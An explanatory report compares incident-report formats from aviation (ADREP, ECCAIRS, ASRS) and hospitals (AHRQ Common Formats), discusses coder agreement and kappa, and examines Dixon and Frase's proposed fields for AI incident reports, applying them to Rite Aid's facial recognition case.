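# Standard incident report formats from aviation and health care, and their use for AI incidents

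## What is a standard incident report, and how does aviation write one?

A standard incident report is a written record of an accident, a near miss or an unsafe condition that uses the same fields, defined the same way, every time. Aviation has kept such records in a common international format since the 1970s, and hospitals and patient-safety bodies have their own formats. A shared format lets an analyst compare a few thousand records, rather than learn from one investigation at a time, and see which faults recur and in which aircraft or hospital wards. In January 2025, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a standard format for reporting failures of artificial intelligence.

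The vocabulary differs between industries. Here, an *incident* is an event that caused harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by chance or because somebody intercepted it. A *hazard* is an unsafe condition that could lead to harm but has not yet produced an event. For example, two drugs in near-identical boxes on one shelf are a hazard. If a nurse picks up the wrong box and a colleague notices in time, that is a near miss. If the patient takes the drug and falls ill, that is an incident.

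Aviation uses "incident" more widely. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets the rules for international civil aviation. *Taxonomy / Using E2* (2026), a set of ICAO training slides, lists three classes, from most to least severe: accident, serious incident and incident. An aviation incident is therefore less severe than an accident, and often it has hurt nobody. ICAO uses the neutral word "occurrence" to cover both accidents and incidents.

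The form has a *schema*, which lists the required and optional fields and the type of entry each accepts (a date, a number, or a choice from a list). The *taxonomy* is the defined set of categories people choose from when a field requires a choice from a list. The form also has a *narrative*, which is a free-text account of what happened. *Coding* means translating a narrative, or an investigation's findings, into the schema's fields and categories.

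Incident reports have fields mostly because analysts can't count narratives, even though a good narrative holds more information. One pilot writes that the approach was "rushed", another that the aircraft was "a bit fast", and a third doesn't mention it. ICAO's 2013 field list, *ECCAIRS Aviation Entities and Attributes*, has an entry for whether the approach was stabilised. A stabilised approach must meet every condition in the definition by 500 feet, including a speed no more than 15 knots above the reference landing speed and a descent of no more than 1,000 feet per minute. An analyst can search that field across countries and years without rereading the reports.

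Fixed fields also make it possible to merge reports. A pilot, a controller and an airport may each report the same near-collision on a runway. The *ECCAIRS Coding Guidance* (2022), by a group of European aviation safety analysts called the Network of Analysts, tells the authority to group these reports under one file number so that one event does not enter the statistics three times.

### How ADREP takes an occurrence apart

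ICAO's Accident/Incident Data Reporting system, ADREP, consists of a taxonomy and a database. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, requires countries to send it reports. ICAO's *E2 & Annex 13 Reporting* (2026) describes the reporting stages. First, the country where an accident happened notifies the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. It also notifies ICAO if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg or is a turbojet. The notification has thirteen lettered items, from the abbreviation "ACCID" or "INCID" to any dangerous goods on board. A preliminary report follows within 30 days, though ICAO plans to drop this stage from ADREP. After the investigation, the country that ran it sends a data report, which is the final report converted into coded fields. ICAO expects a data report for accidents to aircraft above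 2,250 kg and for incidents to aircraft above 5,700 kg.

The coding follows a causal model. In *A Human Factors Approach for the Analysis and the Encoding of Aviation* (2005), Pouliquen, Ferrante and colleagues describe it as a series of questions that an investigator answers in turn. The team came from the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, and a Paris university laboratory.

An aviation incident report begins with the aircraft type, the departure point and destination, and the date and time. Most aviation statistics, such as deaths per year or accidents per region, use only these entries.

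The coder then records what happened as a chain of events and links each event to a phase of flight, such as taxi, initial climb or landing. In an example from the Network of Analysts' guidance, a mix-up over call signs leads to a taxiing error, and the aircraft strays onto the runway. Another aircraft then has to abandon its landing, which is called a go-around. The coder enters four events in order: call sign confusion, taxi clearance deviation, runway incursion and go-around. A record of only the go-around would be accurate but nearly useless for prevention.

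*Descriptive factors* then record how each event happened. They mostly concern aircraft systems, operations and the environment, and each has a modifier that describes what was wrong with the item named.

*Explanatory factors* give the reasons for the descriptive factors they are attached to. Most concern people. ADREP arranges them by the SHELL model, which describes a system by how a person interacts with software (such as procedures), hardware, the environment, and other people ("liveware"). In the current version of ADREP, an explanatory factor has a subject, a modifier, and an entry for the person or organisation concerned. Examples include fatigue and "get-home-itis", a pilot's urge to press on to the destination.

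The ADREP 2000 version listed 493 events, 1,550 descriptive factors and 552 explanatory factors. The list of explanatory factors had 88 entries in 1976 and 142 in 1987. Pouliquen and colleagues see the result as the product of fifty years of investigations worldwide, and think it very unlikely that anyone will find a brand-new cause. ICAO's 2026 slides keep the same layers and add 37 broad occurrence categories, and a coder may pick several. ICAO says on its taxonomy page that an update is under way, so the counts from 2000 indicate scale but may not match the current lists.

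### One accident through the three layers

On 22 June 2003 a Diamond DA-40, a light single-engined aeroplane, lost power during its initial climb at Bernières-d'Ailly in Normandy, and the pilot made a forced landing. The BEA attributed the accident to inadequate design of the fuel system. A service bulletin and an airworthiness directive (a compulsory fix) followed.

Here is how the case might be sorted by ADREP's questions, in plain words rather than the taxonomy's own terms. There are two events, a loss of engine power in the initial climb and then a forced landing in the landing phase. Under the first event, the descriptive factor is the fuel system, with a modifier indicating that it failed to do its job. Under that, the explanatory factor is the system's design, with a modifier for "inadequate", and the organisation concerned is the one that designed it.

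Another coder could reasonably divide the same accident into different events. The CAA of NZ's *Aeroplanes Diamond DA 40 Series* (2023), New Zealand's list of compulsory fixes for the type, includes a modification effective from October 2003. It concerns a thermostat valve in the fuel filter assembly that could malfunction, block the fuel with vapour and cut the power in flight. The list does not link this defect to the French accident, though the defect is consistent with what happened. If the fault was the same, a coder might record the fuel system's failure as the first event and the loss of power as the second. A search for fuel-system failures among the events would find that version of the record but miss the original.

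### From an airline's database to an authority's

The European Commission built the ADREP taxonomy into ECCAIRS, the European Co-ordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems, which despite its name is a program and a data standard. ICAO has run its own ADREP database on ECCAIRS since the early 2000s. According to ICAO's *Introduction to ECCAIRS 2* (2026), the original software was retired after 30 years, and ICAO has moved more than 45,000 records into its successor. After fifty years of a common format, many countries still do not fully comply with their ADREP reporting duties, according to the same slides.

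ECCAIRS 2's *Taxonomy Browser* explains the four kinds of element that make up the ECCAIRS taxonomy. An *entity* is a thing involved in the occurrence, such as an aircraft. Entities can nest, so an engine belongs to an aircraft. An *attribute* is a property of an entity, such as its manufacturer or model. A *value list* holds the permitted answers, often as a tree with several levels, and a *value* is the answer someone picks. Some attributes take only free text, while others take a code with optional text. The full ADREP taxonomy is a subset of the ECCAIRS taxonomy.

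The European Union requires a core of these fields. Annex I of *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) lists what a database must hold for every occurrence that must be reported by law and, as far as possible, for every voluntary report. The table gives the common fields, and its last column shows how they would be filled in for the DA-40 accident, which happened eleven years before the regulation.

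| Field group | Entries required | The DA-40 accident |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Short summary | Forced landing after power loss in climb |
| Filing information | Responsible entity, file number, occurrence status | The authority, its own number, "closed" |
| When | Date in universal time | 22/06/2003 |
| Where | State or area, location | France, Bernières-d'Ailly |
| Classification | Occurrence class, occurrence category | Accident, plus one or more categories |
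| Narrative | Language, text | The authority's account |
| Events | Event type | Loss of power, then forced landing |
| Risk classification | Risk grade | For the authority to assess |

Further compulsory fields depend on the case. If an aircraft was involved, they include its registration, serial number, operator and flight phase, and whether the weather was relevant. Other sets of fields cover air traffic services, aerodromes, and damage and injuries. The headline in the table omits the aircraft type and the place because the Network of Analysts advises against repeating information that has its own field.

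Reporters often lack some of this information. The regulation lets an authority enter "unknown" where the reporter or organisation has not supplied an item, but the authority should avoid this value as far as possible and complete the record later. For the location field, the 2022 guidance distinguishes "not reported", which means that nobody gave the place, from "unknown", which means that nobody can establish it. The field for an aircraft's serial number also allows "N/A", for problems that affect a whole fleet rather than a single aircraft. Analysts need these distinctions to tell whether a missing fact was unobtainable, irrelevant or left out.

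Most large airlines and manufacturers already have their own databases and categories. *Implementation of the ECCAIRS electronic data transfer file (E5X)* (2015), a technical note from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), explains how they send their records to an authority. An organisation first maps its categories onto the European ones (a table that does this is a *crosswalk*), adopts the European taxonomy in its own database, or mixes the two. It then exports its occurrences as XML, a structured text format, in the layout that ECCAIRS prescribes. It zips the XML and any attachments into an E5X file, which the authority opens in ECCAIRS without further conversion. The format is only for transfers from organisations without ECCAIRS to authorities that have it. Smaller reporters can use a web form or an offline document.

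The E5X file uses a shortened version of the taxonomy, the Reduced Interface Taxonomy, which in 2015 still had more than 150 attributes and 120 value lists. EASA shortened it again for the organisations that report to it, and marked each remaining attribute as mandatory or recommended. In its note, EASA tells coders to look for a fitting value at the lowest, most detailed level of a list and to go up a level only if they find none. EASA also promised to keep the structure of the reduced taxonomy unchanged for three years, because any change to the European lists can break the mappings others have built to them.

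The 2015 note is less strict about missing information than the later guidance. When information is unknown or not relevant, the note allows the organisation to either leave the attribute out or send "unknown". A blank in one valid file can therefore mean something different from a blank in another.

Countries outside Europe have similar choices when they report to ICAO. ICAO offers them a free online form, automatic transfer if they adopt the full ECCAIRS 2 system, and a software link from their own national system.

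### How far coders agree

The software can accept a record even if its category was chosen arbitrarily. Acceptance therefore doesn't measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often people who independently code the same event choose the same categories.

The BEA tested it in 2005. Pouliquen and colleagues took ten occurrences from the bureau's General Aviation Bulletin, all with published facts, analysis and causes, and gave them to three pairs of coders, each an investigator and a human factors specialist. The pairs worked separately and highlighted the passages that justified their choices. Each ADREP item that any pair selected counted as total agreement if all three pairs had chosen it, partial agreement if two had, and no agreement if only one had. The three pairs coded the DA-40 case in three different ways.

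Coders disagreed more about explanatory factors (why an occurrence happened) than about events or descriptive factors (what happened and how). This is a problem for prevention, because safety analysts most want to count causes. When the pairs of coders later met and explained their reasoning, they agreed on a final coding for each occurrence.

Ten brief reports on light aircraft are a small and easy sample, and the researchers, who were testing their own method, called the work a pre-validation study. The scoring understated agreement by treating two neighbouring items on the same branch of the tree as a plain disagreement. But it also overstated agreement by counting pairs as agreeing whenever they chose the same explanatory factor, such as "fatigue", even if they had attached it to different events. More important, the coders started from a finished analysis, so the test measured whether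 people pick the same terms for an agreed account, not whether investigators would reach the same account from raw evidence. Disagreement in real investigations could well be larger.

Pouliquen and colleagues, however, prefer investigators to code as they go, because someone coding from a published report has to guess what the investigator had in mind. They say that coding alongside the analysis helped the international team investigating a Boeing 737 accident at Tamanrasset, Algeria, to piece together what happened.

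They give mostly mundane reasons for the differences. Investigators did not always look up a term's definition before choosing it. Some facts could be entered either as an event or as a descriptive factor. It was unclear whether the chain should follow chronological or causal order, and the team later decided to place the causal link as early as possible. The lists contained about 2,600 items, and people knew some parts better than others. The quality of the report also mattered. Coding generally did not vary when the report named a human factor outright, such as fatigue, but coders relied on interpretation when it only hinted at one.

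Records from everyday use point the same way. Hieminga and Turkoglu, in *Risks Associated with Aircraft Maintenance in European Commercial Air Transport*, examined reports from the European Central Repository, the shared database into which national authorities send their ECCAIRS records. Their download held 7,158 maintenance-related occurrences from 2012 to 2016, with 14,055 event-type entries. Only 36% of those entries fell under aircraft maintenance at all, and only 19% went down to the fourth level of the list, where the useful detail sits. The narratives could not always make up for it. Of the 3,910 reports they went through, 1,100 had an empty narrative and 814 had one in a language other than English. (The download reaches back to before the 2014 regulation made a narrative compulsory.)

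Hieminga and Turkoglu then wrote a shorter taxonomy for maintenance, with 13 main categories and 69 subcategories, and asked experts to try it on sample narratives. Six replied. Their choices matched the researcher's main category in 51% of 138 codings, and matched both the main category and subcategory in 31%. The experts mostly thought the new categories described the events better than the old ones did. It seems that users can find a taxonomy suitable and still choose different categories, but the evidence is thin because the study compared only six volunteers with one researcher.

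The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a shorter list of causes. It sorts human error into 19 categories, from slips in the cockpit to management decisions. The Flight Safety Foundation described it in 2001 as a framework to support new investigative methods and accident databases, and the US Navy has used it to track trends in error. Findings on its reliability conflict. *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system* (Olsen and Shorrock, 2010) tested the Australian Defence Force's version at an air traffic control unit and found low agreement in both broad and fine categories. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai and colleagues, 2016) tested 125 safety professionals right after a two-day training course and judged the scheme reliable.

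Defenders of such schemes respond to poor results by saying that coders need more training, and the French team drew much the same conclusion from its own test. Training can teach coders to read the definitions of terms before choosing them. But the professionals in the 2016 test classified causal factors one at a time, after researchers had extracted them from accident reports, so they did not have to decide how many causes an accident had or where one ended and the next began. Training also doesn't help when a report contains only hints of a cause.

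## How do voluntary systems turn people's accounts into comparable data?

ADREP's coders work from investigation findings, but most near misses and hazards are never investigated. The only record of them is what a pilot, nurse or mechanic chooses to write down. Two American systems collect these accounts in bulk and put them into fixed fields. In aviation, people describe the event in their own words and specialists at NASA code it. In health care, hospitals record the event in standard categories, and software checks that the entries follow the rules.

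### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of the accident and opened in April 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for ASRS, and NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish pilots.

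NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the program handles a report. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member fills in a form online or on paper, or an airline forwards a report from its own system. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days, give it a broad category and decide how much more work it needs. If a report describes a danger that somebody could fix now, they send an alert, without names, to whoever is responsible. After one such alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway.

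NASA keeps the broad category of every report and merges reports of the same event into one record. Analysts fully code only a selected portion of these records. During coding, an analyst may phone the reporter to clear up a detail and add the answer to the record. NASA then returns the top of the form, the "ID strip" with the reporter's name and address, and keeps no copy. The analyst removes everything else that could identify someone, colleagues check the coding, and the record enters a public database. NASA then destroys the original report, both paper and electronic. After that, a researcher who doubts a code can check it only against the edited narrative and can't ask the reporter.

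Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA sends reports of accidents to the FAA and the national accident investigators, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice, without removing the names. The database therefore consists mostly of near misses and hazards, many of which NASA, like the rest of aviation, calls incidents.

NASA's *ASRS Coding Form* (2024) is 16 pages long. It starts with the place and time of the incident, but records only the year, month and six-hour block of the day, which makes it harder to match a record to a flight. It then covers weather and light, the aircraft (its type, operator, mission and phase of flight) and any faulty component. The section on people covers each person's job, qualifications and experience, and human factors such as fatigue, distraction and time pressure. If communication broke down, the analyst enters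 who was talking to whom.

The events section records what went wrong (the "anomaly"), who or what detected it, and how it ended. An analyst can also enter that no specific anomaly occurred, so a report can describe only a hazard. The last section, assessments, has a list of contributing factors and a field for the primary problem, which can be marked "ambiguous". The contributing factors apply to the occurrence as a whole, whereas ADREP attaches each cause to a particular step in the sequence of events.

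NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the ASRS newsletter, includes an example of the kind of account that these systems must turn into data. A private pilot flying alone up the California coast called the approach controller at least four times and got no reply. The pilot could not enter the controlled airspace around Monterey without radio contact, and so descended to 1,300 feet to pass beneath its outer ring. The pilot then strayed half a mile into the core of the airspace for about a minute while following the shoreline.

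The newsletter prints the story without its codes, but most of them are easy to guess. The anomaly is an airspace violation, the flight crew detected it, and the result is "exited penetrated airspace". The assessments are harder to guess because the pilot blames a loss of situational awareness, the decision to fly under the airspace rather than over it, and radio reception that has been poor south of Carmel for years. Analysts might disagree about whether to enter human factors or "ambiguous" as the primary problem.

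NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that the agency does not verify or validate reports. Even good witnesses can misperceive or misremember events. The FAA notes that senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in clear-air turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The FAA regards a report to NASA as evidence of a "constructive attitude". It may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

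- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in any enforcement action over the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA stamps the report's ID strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing. The FAA may not use the report as evidence unless it concerns an accident or a crime. But if the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still pursue the case, and the pilot then needs the strip. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA added a similar protection in October 2026, when it issued an order to shield some of the safety information that industry groups share voluntarily.

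ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in 2023, or 408 every working day. It received 11,992 in June 2026. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, gives an upper estimate of 126,000 reports a year, with 107,100 of those expected to come through airlines. The airlines use their own forms and send NASA selected fields from them, so the analysts have to put most of the accounts into a uniform format.

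### The Common Formats for hospitals

A 2005 US law set up a similar bargain for health care. Hospitals may report events in confidence to patient safety organisations, which analyse them for their members. With limited exceptions, nobody can demand those reports for use in a lawsuit. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) wrote the Common Formats, which are optional, to make reports from different hospitals comparable.

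The formats cover three types of report, as defined by AHRQ (2024). An incident is an event that reached the patient, whether or not it caused harm. A near miss is an event that did not reach the patient, and an unsafe condition is a hazard. If a patient takes the wrong drug and is unharmed, AHRQ counts an incident, while a definition based on harm would count a near miss. Anyone merging AHRQ's records with others therefore has to check the harm field as well as the report type.

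Every report has a set of general fields. AHRQ's *Generic Dashboard*, which summarises the national data, breaks events down by report type, event type, location, contributing factors, harm and the patient's age group. Further fields depend on the kind of event. Version 1.2, from 2012, had nine such modules:

- blood products
- devices and supplies, including health software
- falls
- infections caught in care
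- medication
- childbirth
- pressure ulcers
- surgery and anaesthesia
- blood clots in the veins

A data dictionary defines each field. AHRQ's *Common Formats for Reporting on Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2017), the notice that announced Version 2.0, describes technical rules for software developers, including the valid values for each field and "conditional and go-to logic". With this logic, a nurse who reports a fall can go straight to the questions about falls and skip those about transfusions. Version 2.0 divided the fields into a core set for national use and a supplemental set that hospitals can keep for their own analysis. AHRQ made this version smaller than the last to reduce the work of reporting. The narrative stays in the record, mainly for local use.

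AHRQ's *How Does the NPSD Work?* describes how reports reach the national database, the Network of Patient Safety Databases (NPSD). A hospital reports to its patient safety organisation, which may pass the data to a privacy centre. The centre removes anything that could identify patients, staff or hospitals and sends the rest to the network. AHRQ also has formats for nursing homes and community pharmacies, but the network has only ever received data in the hospital format. It held 3,766,017 events at the end of 2025.

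That total comes from few contributors. The US health department's inspector general surveyed patient safety organisations for *Patient Safety Organizations* (HHS OIG, 2019). Of the 74 that replied, 31 neither accepted reports in the Common Formats nor translated reports into them. Eighteen organisations had sent data to the national network, and three of them supplied 87% of the records. Forty of the 74 said the formats captured too little information, and 31 said they captured too much.

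The inspector general also found heavy use of the category "other". One general hospital put up to half of its events there, and one patient safety organisation said that up to 80% of the events it received were in that category. A rehabilitation hospital wants to know whether a patient fell during physical therapy, but a format designed for general hospitals may not include that question. Reports filed under "other" are valid entries in a standard format, but an analyst can learn little from counting them.

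Hospitals valued the scheme locally. About 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent later events. Much of that benefit came from confidentially discussing cases with other hospitals, which doesn't require a national format.

Little had improved by the time of HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025). AHRQ had publicised the programme, updated some guidance and run a pilot study on analysing free text, but it had declined to accept data in other formats. In 2022 the national network received 200,110 reports from three organisations, while one organisation told the inspector general that it collects 500,000 a year. Of 44 organisations that worked with hospitals in 2023, 23 used some version of the Common Formats. Of the five organisations the inspector general interviewed, four had modified the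 formats for their own use and the fifth didn't use them, so their data may not be comparable even with each other's.

The 2025 review suggests that AI could map hospitals' own records and narratives onto the Common Formats, or that the network could send the same query to many local databases and combine the answers. AHRQ accepted the review's recommendations. Such software could reduce the work of translating records, but it can't recover details that nobody recorded.

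NHS England's Learn from Patient Safety Events service takes records from hospitals' own incident software or an online form, without a patient safety organisation in between. Staff grade physical and psychological harm separately.

### Do staff grade harm the same way?

The harm field matters a great deal, because hospitals use it to decide which events to investigate. Researchers usually test such a field with *kappa*, a measure of inter-rater agreement that allows for lucky matches:

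κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agreed, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they use each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two nurses each sort the same 100 reports into "harm" and "no harm", and each puts 90 under "no harm". By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If they agree on 86%, kappa is 0.22. If each had split the reports evenly, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86% would give a kappa of 0.72. The 51% match in Hieminga and Turkoglu's test of maintenance categories is raw agreement, so it can't be compared directly with a kappa.

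In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) gave 287 nurses at two South Korean hospitals a questionnaire with nine short scenarios, such as a drug overdose and surgery on the wrong part of the body. The nurses graded the harm in each and judged whether it was permanent, temporary or of unknown duration. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.21 for harm and 0.28 for duration. Both values count as "fair" agreement on the scale the researchers used, one band above "slight".

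The published counts behind the first figure show that two nurses picked at random chose the same harm category about 36% of the time, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Agreement was highest on wrong-site surgery, which 203 nurses put in the most severe category. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 chose moderate harm, 66 chose severe harm and 103 chose the category for events that may have contributed to a death. This disagreement is understandable because the harm depends on what the doctors do with the result.

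Lee and colleagues say the study applies AHRQ's harm scale, but its seven categories follow an American index for medication errors, and two of them are kinds of near miss. The study is therefore not a clean test of AHRQ's own scale, which has five steps from no harm to death. Two earlier studies they cite did use AHRQ's scale and found kappas of 0.45 and 0.48. Fleiss' kappa also treats all disagreements as equal. If one nurse chose "severe", a second nurse who chose "moderate" would count as disagreeing just as much as one who chose "near miss".

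The researchers blame the low agreement on a lack of education in assessing harm, and call for practical training. Their data only partly support this. Nearly all the nurses (283) had already received patient safety training, and 180 said it had covered the grades and criteria for reporting. But most had learned from lectures and brochures, and only 40 from discussing cases, so practice with real examples might still help. The study did not compare nurses before and after training. Inexperience doesn't explain the low agreement well either. Lee and colleagues describe the raters in one of the earlier studies as about as inexperienced as the Korean nurses, yet those raters reached 0.48.

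### Why the totals are not rates

Even perfectly coded reports would not show how often these events happen. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the 39% drop is not evidence that flying became that much safer. Dividing by the number of flights would help, but the share of events that people report would still be unknown, and it can change whenever an airline starts forwarding its reports or a union encourages members to file.

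The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that valid conclusions about a whole population require probability sampling, in which each member has a known chance of selection. Volunteers, however, select themselves. The penalty waiver in ASRS probably also affects which incidents are reported, because it gives people the most reason to report when they may have broken a rule. The FAA advises against using ASRS data for distributions or trends in general, and recommends using them to find hazards that deserve further study. AHRQ warns on its dashboards that the national data are not a representative sample and cannot be used to calculate the incidence or prevalence of patient safety problems.

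Health officials estimate rates of harm in other ways. The inspector general sampled hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, and found that 27% had suffered harm in 2008 and 25% in 2018. Hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems had missed 49% of the harm events in the later sample. AHRQ publishes a separate set of Common Formats for surveillance, which reached Version 1.0 in July 2024. Reviewers use these to search patients' past medical records for listed types of harm, whether or not anyone reported them at the time.

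## What did Dixon and Frase propose that an AI incident report contain?

Before proposing what a report should contain, Dixon and Frase (2024) called for combining three kinds of report in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*: mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports on events the law does not cover, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Their main evidence that voluntary reporting is not enough comes from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 voluntary reports from the state over a similar period. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because the Joint Commission collects only events that cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. A mandatory system misses whatever its rules do not cover, and Dixon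 and Frase expect voluntary and citizen reports to pick up new kinds of harm. They also wanted one national authority to set minimum requirements for every agency, and left the contents of the report to a second paper.

### The nine components

That second paper, Dixon and Frase's *AI Incidents* (2025), lists nine components, each with one or more elements.

| Component | Elements |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident; near miss |
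| Type of harm | Physical; environmental; economic and financial; reputational; public interest; human and fundamental rights; psychological |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors; other factors |
| Severity factors | Level of severity; duration; frequency; exposed population size; distribution of harm; remediability; optionality |
| Technical information | AI system card; AI model card; datasheet |
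| Context and circumstances | Sector; purpose of the system; location; start and end dates; who reported the event; safeguards and policies already in place |
| Entities and individuals | AI actors; affected stakeholders |
| Incident response | Mitigation, termination and so on |
| Ethical impact | An assessment using UNESCO's tool or the OECD's AI Principles |

The seven types of harm come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The "public interest" type covers harm to critical infrastructure and the social fabric. One event can cause several types of harm.

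Among the severity factors, remediability means whether anyone can restore the victims to at least as good a position as before. Distribution of harm means whether one person or group suffered disproportionately. Optionality is people's ability to challenge, correct or opt out of what the system produces. Frequency is how often affected people experience the harm.

The technical information consists of documents that a developer writes about its product. A model card describes a model, its intended use, and the data used to train and evaluate it. A system card covers the whole system, including its code, and a datasheet describes how and why the training data was collected. Dixon and Frase compare these documents to nutrition labels and want companies to submit them with every mandatory report.

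Dixon and Frase separate technical factors from other factors partly to distinguish unintentional from intentional harm, but the two divisions don't match. Their examples of technical factors include data poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately corrupts a model's training data, and their examples of other factors include weak governance, which usually isn't deliberate. A regulator that wants to count intentional harms would need a separate field for intent.

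Companies would complete the whole list in a mandatory report, and could leave parts blank in a voluntary one. Citizens would get a short form covering what happened, the AI system and the circumstances. None of the nine components is a narrative. Dixon and Frase name an "incident description" as essential for citizens' reports, and they let regulators add free-text fields, but a regulator who copied the table exactly would have no account of the event to check the codes against.

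### Where the list came from

Dixon and Frase write that they examined twelve AI databases and documents, though their table names fourteen. Four are databases of AI incidents or vulnerabilities, and the rest are mostly frameworks for classifying AI systems, harms and risks. None of the fourteen covered every component.

They also examined seven reporting systems from other sectors. Two belong to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Three come from health care, including AHRQ's Common Formats, and two come from cybersecurity. The seven do not include ADREP or ASRS, although the 2024 paper mentions ASRS in passing.

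Two components, near misses and existing safeguards, came mainly from these older systems, which record both more rigorously than the AI sources do. A near miss resembles an incident in everything except the outcome, and can reveal what stopped the harm. For example, a self-driving car might run a stop sign at an empty junction. The safeguards field comes from transport and health care, where reports record the lifesaving equipment, policies and procedures in place at the time. A safeguard that many reports name probably isn't working.

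The borrowed term has changed its meaning slightly, because Dixon and Frase define a near miss by the absence of harm, unlike AHRQ.

Dixon and Frase wanted the list to be easy to use in many sectors, adaptable to new technology, and useful to policymakers and researchers. They judged for themselves whether it met these goals and reported no trial in which people filled in the fields, so it is unknown how consistently different people would fill them in.

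### Hazards and severity

The OECD counts near misses as a kind of hazard. Dixon and Frase separate the two because they want the law to require reports of near misses but not of hazards. They think voluntary reporting suits hazards better, since developers can use the information to improve safeguards before anything happens. They also warn that reports of general issues and risks could overwhelm a mandatory system.

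Near misses could also overwhelm a mandatory reporting system. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries and cited an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. They found that near-miss reporting systems tend to be voluntary. A chatbot with millions of users might give dangerous advice many times a day to people who ignore it, and each case could be a near miss under Dixon and Frase's definition. A mandatory system would need a minimum level of potential harm, which Dixon and Frase's list does not set.

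Dixon and Frase do not set a severity scale. They say that severity depends heavily on context, and that people, organisations and governments judge it differently. Only one of their AI sources had a systematic method, and it was meant to assess the risks of possible uses rather than past events. They plan to collect the seven factors first and develop a scale later.

This is a reasonable order of work, but one of the seven factors is "level of severity", meaning how acutely the harm affected people. Without a scale, one company might write "serious" and another "4 out of 5". Even a scale wouldn't guarantee consistent ratings, since the South Korean nurses had one and still reached only fair agreement.

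### The list applied to Rite Aid

One of Dixon and Frase's examples is the use of facial recognition by Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. It is incident 619 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports on AI harms. (Frase sat on the board of the organisation that oversees the database.) Most of the details are allegations from a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. Rite Aid settled the complaint in December 2023.

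Rite Aid used its facial recognition system from October 2012 to July 2020, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 619*. Chain Store Age, a trade magazine, reported that Rite Aid hired two companies to help build a collection of "persons of interest". They gathered tens of thousands of images, many of low quality, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Progressive Grocer reported that after an alert, employees followed customers around the shop, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, describes a search of an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

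The FTC (2023) found that false matches were more likely at stores in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white. Stores in New York, Los Angeles, Baltimore and other large cities used the system without telling customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse* (2023). Inside Privacy explains that the settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and requires it to set up a monitoring programme if it later wants to use such systems for certain purposes.

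The table enters these public accounts in Dixon and Frase's fields.

| Element | Entry | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident | Yes |
| Type of harm | Fundamental rights, psychological, economic | Yes |
| Technical factors | False matches, made likelier by poor images | Partly |
| Other factors | Poor training; no tracking of false matches | Yes |
| Remediability | Unknown | No |
| Level of severity | Searches, expulsions, police calls | Partly |
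| Distribution of harm | More false matches in Black and Asian areas | Yes |
| Exposed population size | Unknown | No |
| Duration | Nearly eight years for the system; unknown for each person | Partly |
| Optionality | Very little, as customers did not know | Yes |
| Frequency | Unknown | No |
| System card, model card, datasheet | None | No |
| Purpose and sector | Spotting suspected shoplifters; retail | Yes |
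| Start and end date | October 2012 to July 2020 | Yes |
| Location | Stores in large US cities | Partly |
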